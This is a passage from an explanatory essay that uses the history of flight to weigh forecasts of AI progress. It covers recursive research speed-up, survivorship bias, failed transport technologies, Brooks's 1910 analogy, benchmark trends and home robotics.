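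Whether AI research speeds up further depends on the same balance. Suppose that its speed has just doubled, and that the next doubling takes r times as much research as the last one:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × r / 2

Christiano's example assumes that r is 1, so each wait is half as long as the last. If r is 2, the waits stay the same and progress is exponential. If r is 3, each wait is 50% longer than the last, and progress slows even though AI is doing much of the research. Nobody has a reliable estimate of r for AI research as a whole. AI that speeds up the training of language models may also do less to help researchers find an alternative to them. Even so, AI's contribution to AI research is the strongest reason to think that a new paradigm could arrive sooner in AI than the history of flight suggests.

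### The inventions people remember

People remember flight because it succeeded after famous experts had doubted it. Suppose experts dismiss 100 proposed inventions and 10 of them eventually work. If people remember all 10 successes but only 2 of the failures, the dismissed ideas will seem to have succeeded 83% of the time (10 out of 12), when the true rate is 10%. The airplane is a good reason not to treat expert doubt as proof that something is impossible, but it provides very little evidence about how often the doubters are wrong.

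Many transport technologies have also disappointed. Brooks reported in the summer of 2026 that the vehicles companies now call flying cars can't drive on roads, and that none had entered commercial service. One manufacturer had sold six single-seat aircraft at four million dollars each. All the companies that tried to commercialise the Hyperloop, a plan to send passenger capsules through low-pressure tubes, have closed. Concorde worked well as a machine, but it stopped flying in 2003, and airline passengers now cross the Atlantic more slowly than they could in 1976.

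Flying cars and supersonic airliners could fly, but they mostly failed because of cost, noise and inconvenience. They are a reason to be cautious about economic forecasts, but they don't show that an AI system capable of matching people at most work is impossible. Such a system could succeed in a laboratory and still be too expensive or unreliable for employers.

Sceptics can choose a convenient example too. People landed on the Moon 59 years after 1910, though it sounds impossibly distant for an airplane pilot of that year. Engineers also began developing rockets while airplanes were still improving quickly. Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926. So even if Brooks is right that AI needs a different technology, as spaceflight needed rockets, researchers may be developing it while language models continue to improve.

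The airplane is one example, and people picked it because they already knew how it ended. It would be better to collect many attempts to build something that already existed in nature, including failed ones, and see how long each took. Kokotajlo called for such a study in 2021, but no one has done one yet. He thought that if flight turned out to be typical, this would be strong evidence for an early date.

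### 1900, 1910 or 1920?

Brooks chose 1910 as the equivalent of AI in 2020. The choice of year matters for forecasting because each one implies a different use for present trends:

| AI resembles | What that would mean | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | An essential principle is missing | An important ability stays near zero for years despite more compute and training, until a different method provides it |
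| 1910 | The basic principle works, but the best designs are still unknown | Methods change often and trends bend, but abilities keep spreading to unfamiliar tasks |
| 1920 | Present trends are a good guide for decades | Forecasts made in advance stay accurate for many years, including on tasks that developers did not train for |

Brooks expects current AI to improve for decades without reaching human level, just as airplanes improved without getting any closer to the Moon. Rising benchmark scores alone therefore can't show whether he is right, because they are about as likely either way. A better test is whether AI gains an ability that sceptics had said was out of reach, which is why Carlini asks them to name one in advance.

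ARC-AGI-3 comes close to such a test. The best score rose from almost zero to over 60% between March and September 2026, which is hard to explain if AI lacks a principle for working out unfamiliar rules, though the games are far simpler than most jobs. The case for comparing AI to airplanes in 1920 is also weak, because METR's measure of task length has a short history and its growth rate changed sharply in 2024. For work on a computer, 1910 is the closest match, since AI clearly works but nobody has a long, stable record of progress to extrapolate.

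In physical work, AI may be closer to where airplanes were in 1900. Brooks wrote in the summer of 2026 that nobody had demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its stairs, clutter and narrow gaps. He also had not seen a reliable demonstration of a robot that could help an elderly person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet. This is one expert's judgement, but he co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. If robots' success rates in unfamiliar homes rise steadily as developers add data and computing power, robots will look more like the airplanes of 1910, which already worked on the right principle. If the rates stay near zero until developers try a different method, the comparison with 1900 will have been right.
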